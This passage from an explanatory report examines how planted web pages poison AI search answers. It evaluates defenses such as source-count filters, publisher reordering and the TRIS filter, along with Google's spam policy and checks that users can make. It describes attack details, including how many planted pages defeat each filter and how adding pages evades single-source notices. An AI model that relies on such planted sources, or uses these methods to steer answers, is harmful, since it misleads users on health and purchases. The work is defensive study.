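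Luo and Chen think the instruction makes a model pay attention to a fake brand it would otherwise have passed over. The wording may also be partly responsible, because the models were told to look for support from several sources, and the fake brand was the main subject of three pages, more than many real brands had. Expressing doubt in the question did help in Guerra and colleagues' test, where each subject had only one planted page.

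Two other defenses removed brands after the model had written its answer. One kept a brand only if the same model had named it when it had no pages to read. On the six open-weights models, this filter removed 95% of the fakes, but also 68% of the real recommendations. It would also remove almost any company founded since the model's training. The filter leaves little reason to search the web, because the answer can contain only brands the model would have named without searching.

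The other filter required a minimum number of the ten pages to mention a brand. The table shows how changing the minimum affected the results.

| Pages that must mention the brand | Fakes removed | Real recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |

The filter started to work at a minimum of four pages because the fake brand was on exactly three. Luo and Chen knew that number because they had altered the pages themselves, but a search company can't know how many pages a publisher has planted. A minimum of two should be enough to stop a single planted page and would remove fewer real recommendations. But on a narrow question, a minimum of two could easily leave nothing to recommend.

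The last defense reordered the pages the model read, putting publications with editorial control first, then commercial sites, then user-generated ones. On the six open-weights models, this cut the fooled rate from 50.4% to 42.1% without removing any recommendations. It stopped 219 fake recommendations but led to 106 new ones, presumably because some altered pages were on editorial or commercial sites and moved up the list.

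That test may understate the benefit of reordering. The researchers altered the top three pages regardless of who published them, whereas someone planting a page will find it much easier to post on a forum than in a newspaper. But reordering also penalizes people who post good information on forums, because it ranks an owner's careful review below a shop's product listing. The sorting was also crude, since Luo and Chen classified 63 sites by hand and counted every other site as commercial. A personal website like Thomas Germain's would probably have ranked above every forum on their list.

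Reordering search results can do little for a question like the one about Ulvexa. If the promoter's page is the only relevant result, the model has nothing else to use, whether the page ranks first or tenth. Rank also hardly mattered for Zhu and colleagues' research tools.

### What happens when every source fails the test

Bin Munir and colleagues designed TRIS to protect closed collections with three filters. The first groups the retrieved texts by meaning and keeps the largest group. The second discards texts whose opening words nearly repeat the question, as PoisonedRAG's planted texts do. The third uses a model to check whether each text contradicts the model's existing knowledge, and by default it runs only when the other two disagree. With five planted texts per question and 50 texts retrieved, TRIS cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%.

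The researchers also tried one planted text per question. The attack never succeeded, with or without TRIS, so this test can't show whether TRIS helps against a single text. With two planted texts, the success rate fell from 47% without TRIS to 8% with it.

In the test closest to a narrow question, the system retrieved only five texts. Five texts had also been planted for each question, so the model probably had few or no genuine ones to read. The attack succeeded in 85% to 93% of cases despite TRIS. Bin Munir and colleagues blame the grouping step, which is unreliable with so few texts. TRIS's fallback may also have contributed. If the filters reject every text, TRIS gives the model all of them so that the system can still answer, which means the model reads the planted texts even when the filters have caught them all.

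TRIS's knowledge check has a related limit. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the check reached no verdict and kept every text. That is right for genuine news, but it leaves no protection against an invented name. The other two filters caught all 30 planted texts in that test. However, the filter that looks for a repeated question accounted for most of the filtering in the main experiment, and it might also reject a genuine help page that opens with the user's question.

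### Declining to answer, or admitting how little there is

When no source passes, a system could decline to answer instead of falling back on the rejected texts, but AI search has not always done this well. The Decoder's *ChatGPT search provides inaccurate sources even for OpenAI partner publishers* describes an early test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. ChatGPT's search gave wrong or partly wrong information about the source in 153 of 200 cases and reported finding no source in only seven. More recently, ChatGPT answered that most of Guerra and colleagues' invented subjects did not exist, as long as no page described them, but recognizing that there is no source is easier than deciding how to treat one that exists.

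Whether a tool should decline to answer from a single source depends on how many such answers are false and how much harm a false one could do. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 narrow questions have one source each and that 50 of those sources are planted. A tool that declines all 1,000 blocks 50 false claims but withholds 950 true answers. This hurts users who want a small museum's opening hours or a rare spare part, as well as the honest sites that have the information. That is a bad trade for museum hours, but it could be a good one for a supplement that somebody might give to a child, because a false answer there can do much more harm than no answer.

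Telling the user that there is only one source has much smaller drawbacks. An answer about Ulvexa could begin, "The only page I found about this product belongs to the company that sells it." The parent would then learn some of what a list of links would have shown, and an honest small site would keep its place in the answer. The notice has to come early in the answer, where people will read it. But in the invented example, 950 of the 1,000 notices would accompany true answers, so many people might learn to ignore them.

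A publisher could also avoid the notice by planting more pages, which Liu and colleagues' purchase showed can be quick and cheap. A tool that only counted links could treat every post as a separate source. For the notice to be useful, the tool has to count independent sources, which means checking for shared wording, accounts or phone numbers.

A page's age is another useful clue. A search company can record when its crawler first found a page, so it could tell the parent that every page about Ulvexa had appeared in the past month. Showing the date is better than rejecting recent pages, which would also exclude product recalls and new research. But the date won't help against a planted page that has been online for years.

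### Sources with something to sell

Google may already be treating self-interested sources differently. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray examined AI Overviews for 100 searches for the best business software of various types, on three dates between April and June 2026. The answers cited 323 lists in which a company ranked its own product, usually first. In 224 of those cases (69%), the answer did not recommend that company. For example, the answer to a search for the best survey software cited two of Pollfish's own lists but recommended four rivals from those lists.

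*Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a later figure from Ray of 83% for how often companies were left out of answers that cited their lists. Ray interprets this to mean that Google now separates the pages it cites from the companies it recommends.

The figures fit that interpretation but don't prove that Google changed anything, because an obscure company might not have been recommended before April either. As Rijo points out, Ray also has a commercial interest, since consultants in this field sell help to companies that Google has penalized. If Ray is right, small companies are hurt most. Well-known companies that ranked themselves first could still get recommended, apparently because many other sites recommended them too. Relying on other sites' recommendations makes attention harder to buy, but it also makes it harder for a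 good new product to get noticed.

This approach works in a crowded market because the answer can leave out the company that wrote the list and still name its rivals. When a user asks about Ulvexa by name, the answer can't substitute something else.

Ray also found AI Overviews and Claude adding warnings to answers about the best search-optimization experts. Google's answer described the industry as "saturated with self-proclaimed experts". General warnings like this help on subjects known for spam, but they are less likely to appear for a new, unknown product name.

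### Google's spam policy

On 15 May 2026, Google updated its spam policy to cover AI answers. Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* explains that the policy applies to spam tactics that get a site or brand featured in those answers.

Google's *Latest documentation updates* calls the change a clarification. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026), which covers the BBC's follow-up to the hot dog story, likewise reports that Google says it was already enforcing these rules. The new wording therefore makes the rules clearer to publishers, but it isn't evidence that Google has become better at catching planted pages.

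Google looks for violations with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policy lists fake customer-support details as an example of fraud and also covers spam that users post in forums and comments. In October 2026 Google expanded its advice to site owners on preventing such posts. The advice now mentions tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*).

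The threat of a lower search rank should worry a company that depends on its website, but it will hardly worry someone with a disposable account or a week-old website. Ray analyzed more than 40 sites that began losing search traffic around 20 January 2026, many of which had published hundreds of articles calling their own brand the best. The losses often spread to the rest of the site. Those sites also used other dubious tactics, so the articles may not have been the only cause.

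A single planted page is also hard to detect. Many of the policy's rules concern things like mass-produced pages, copied text, hidden words and purchased links, and a planted page may involve none of them. A page about Ulvexa that exists to mislead AI search violates the policy, but it could look like an honest company's product page. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites the Cornell Tech study of planted comments as a reason enforcement at the source is difficult.

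Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site. This is reasonable for most pages, but it can help a planted one, and it may be one reason why Gemini used Guerra and colleagues' pages so much more often when they were on an established site. Google separately forbids outsiders to publish on a site mainly to benefit from its search ranking, but it doesn't apply that rule to sites designed for user posts, such as forums. There it has to rely on its ban on user-generated spam, so it has to distinguish a planted recommendation from a sincere one.

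Google also lets users choose sites they want to see more often. On 27 May 2026 it began extending this feature, called "preferred sources", to AI Overviews and AI Mode. This may help with news and other well-covered subjects, but it won't help the parent with Ulvexa unless one of their chosen sites has written about the product.

### What a user can check

Few people check the sources of an AI answer. Ray cites a 2025 Pew Research study in which users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits. An answer that affects someone's health or money is worth a few minutes of checking, though checking every answer would defeat the purpose of AI search.

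Opening the links can show whether several sources all come from one. Pages that share whole sentences, an odd statistic or a phone number probably have a common origin. Independent sources learned the fact in different ways. For example, a laboratory might have tested a supplement, while a hospital treated people who took it. Models sometimes make up recommendations from a community of users, so if an answer includes such recommendations for a product, they should also appear on a linked page.

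It also matters who wrote the page and what they gain if people believe it. In 74% of Luo and Chen's 225 product searches, at least one of the top three results was on a user-generated site, where readers can learn little about the author from a familiar site name. Even an official-looking address isn't always safe, since criminals have put false airline phone numbers on hacked government and university websites. A company's phone number is safer to take from its own app, a bill or the back of a bank card. A company whose official site lists no number may not offer phone support, as with Swiggy.

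A user can check whether an unfamiliar name existed before the advertisement or forum post that mentioned it. An ordinary search for the exact name, limited to earlier dates, may find nothing. The user can also ask the same model with search turned off. If the model has no information about the name, its earlier answer probably depended entirely on the pages it found. Neither result proves that the product is a hoax, because genuine new products also lack a history. But a genuine medicine should have some records that its seller didn't write, such as a regulator's approval.

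The parent can also ask a broader question that leaves out the product's name. If the label on Ulvexa lists its ingredients, the parent can look up whether each one is safe for a child of that age. Many genuine pages probably address that question, and the promoter's page would have to compete with them. The label could also be false, so this check can reveal a dangerous ingredient but can't show that the bottle is safe.
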